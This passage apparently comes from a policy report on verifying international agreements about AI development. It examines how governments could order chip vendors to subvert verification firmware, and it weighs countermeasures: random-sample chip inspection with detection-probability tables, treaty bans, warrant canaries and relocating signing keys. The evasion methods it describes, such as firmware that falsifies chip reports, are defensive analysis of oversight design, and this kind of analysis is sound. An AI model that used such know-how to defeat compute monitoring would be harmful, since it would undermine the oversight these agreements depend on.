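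Either state can still disrupt a system of parallel devices by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A wrong answer would lock the chip in Aarne and Petrie's design, while in Cankaya's it would cause the result to be withheld and trigger an investigation. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults to tolerate. A smaller country with no chip industry could also rely on the two blocs' devices, as long as it believed the blocs would not collude against it.

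### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can check the firmware directly, without relying on the vendor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready yet.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the vendor has put targeted firmware on 20 of them. Inspectors choose chips at random and examine a fraction *f* of the total. Each subverted chip escapes with probability 1 − f, so if there are *m* subverted chips, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

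P = 1 − (1 − f)^m.

If they examine 500 chips, *f* is 0.05 and

P = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

With 1,000 chips, the chance rises to about 88%. It depends heavily on how many chips the government has subverted:

| Subverted chips | 500 examined | 1,000 examined | 2,000 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99% |

Sampling is therefore better at catching the widespread changes needed to hide a large amount of computing than at finding one chip that leaks a secret. Repeated sampling also helps. If the same 20 chips stayed subverted, three separate random samples of 500 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

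All these figures assume that the check does not depend on the chip's own report. If subverted firmware could falsify that report, inspectors could query all 10,000 chips and find nothing. They need to read the memory with their own equipment and compare the contents with a version they trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that, at least for the first code that runs at start-up, this may require removing a chip's layers and scanning its memory with a microscope, which destroys the chip. Examining 500 H100s this way, at $30,000 each, would cost $15 million in hardware alone.

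The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every subverted chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of detection with 500 chips falls from 64% to about 40%. Inspectors must also choose the chips themselves and isolate them immediately, or the operator could restore the clean firmware before the examination.

A 64% chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya uses a model in which a state that wants to avoid exposure will not cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by its loss if caught exceeds its expected gain. At 64%, the loss would have to be more than about 1.6 times the expected gain. The loss will be smaller if the state can plausibly blame the vendor or a technical fault, so the agreement needs a procedure for investigating suspicious chips.

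### Treaty bans and duties to notify

A treaty could forbid each government from ordering vendors to subvert verification hardware. But a vendor that received such an order might not be able to use the treaty as a defence. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty obligation binds American courts only if the treaty was meant to take effect directly or Congress has passed a law to implement it. A later statute can also override a treaty within the United States. In Britain and Australia, treaties generally need legislation before they change domestic law.

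Each legislature could write the ban into its surveillance laws and exempt a public list of devices from compulsory orders. This would give an unwilling vendor a good argument in court. But the hearing might still be secret, and nobody would raise the argument if the vendor was willing to help. A Chinese vendor probably could not rely on a court to enforce the exemption.

The treaty might instead require vendors to tell the relying state about any order that affected its hardware, but a gag order would forbid this. In countries such as Australia, where breaking a gag order can mean prison, a company's staff are likely to fear prison more than a breach of a treaty that binds only governments. If the government had to disclose orders instead, the officials who administered the treaty might not have clearance to know about those from an intelligence agency.

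Requiring the vendor to disclose updates would work better than requiring it to disclose orders. The rule could require the vendor to give both states every firmware image and its source code 30 days before release, whatever the reason for the change. The vendor would not have to reveal whether a government had asked for anything. A government could still order the vendor to withhold an image, but a device that required co-signatures or a log entry would refuse to install it.

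### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a regular statement that a company has received no secret orders. If the company stops publishing it, readers can infer that it has received such an order. The company hopes that this silence, unlike an announcement, does not violate a gag order. In 2016 Reddit dropped its canary from its annual report, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment.

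Courts have not clearly settled whether the US government could force a company to keep publishing a statement that had become false. A company could argue that this would be compelled speech. The government can also restrict the original statement. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected Twitter's claim that it had a constitutional right to publish exact figures for the national-security demands it received. Australia goes further for warrants for journalists' phone and internet records, where a 2015 law makes it an offence to disclose even that no such warrant exists.

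A canary would also give a relying state very little information. Its disappearance would not show whether the order concerned firmware or an ordinary customer's email account. A large vendor that also runs cloud services might receive its first order within months, after which the canary would be useless. A canary would also give no warning if the government had secretly recruited an engineer.

The ACLU suggests a related promise, in which a company publicly states that its signature means an update contains no malware, including any requested by a government. The promise might strengthen a later argument in an American court that a forced signature makes the company say something false. It would help only a company that wanted to fight the order.

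### Moving the signing key to a third country

An American vendor could keep its signing key in Switzerland so that nobody in the United States could use it directly. This would offer little protection if the American head office could still instruct the Swiss staff. American courts can generally order a company to produce material it controls, even material it stores abroad. Congress confirmed this in 2018 for data held by communications providers. A Chinese parent company has similar control over its foreign subsidiaries.

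The signing key would be safer with an independent Swiss foundation that could refuse the vendor's requests. The US government could still order the vendor to submit subverted firmware with a false description, so the foundation would need to examine the code. The foundation would also be subject to Swiss law and pressure from other governments. If it refused to sign, or a court suspended its work, customers everywhere would have to wait for their patches.

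Keeping the signing key in a neutral country offers less reassurance than it may seem to. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. The company sold rigged machines to governments that trusted it partly because it was Swiss. A state relying on verification hardware would therefore need its own representatives to take part in the signing, or a device that also required the state's own signature. Either arrangement would protect the state by giving it shared control over signing, which would make the key's location matter much less.
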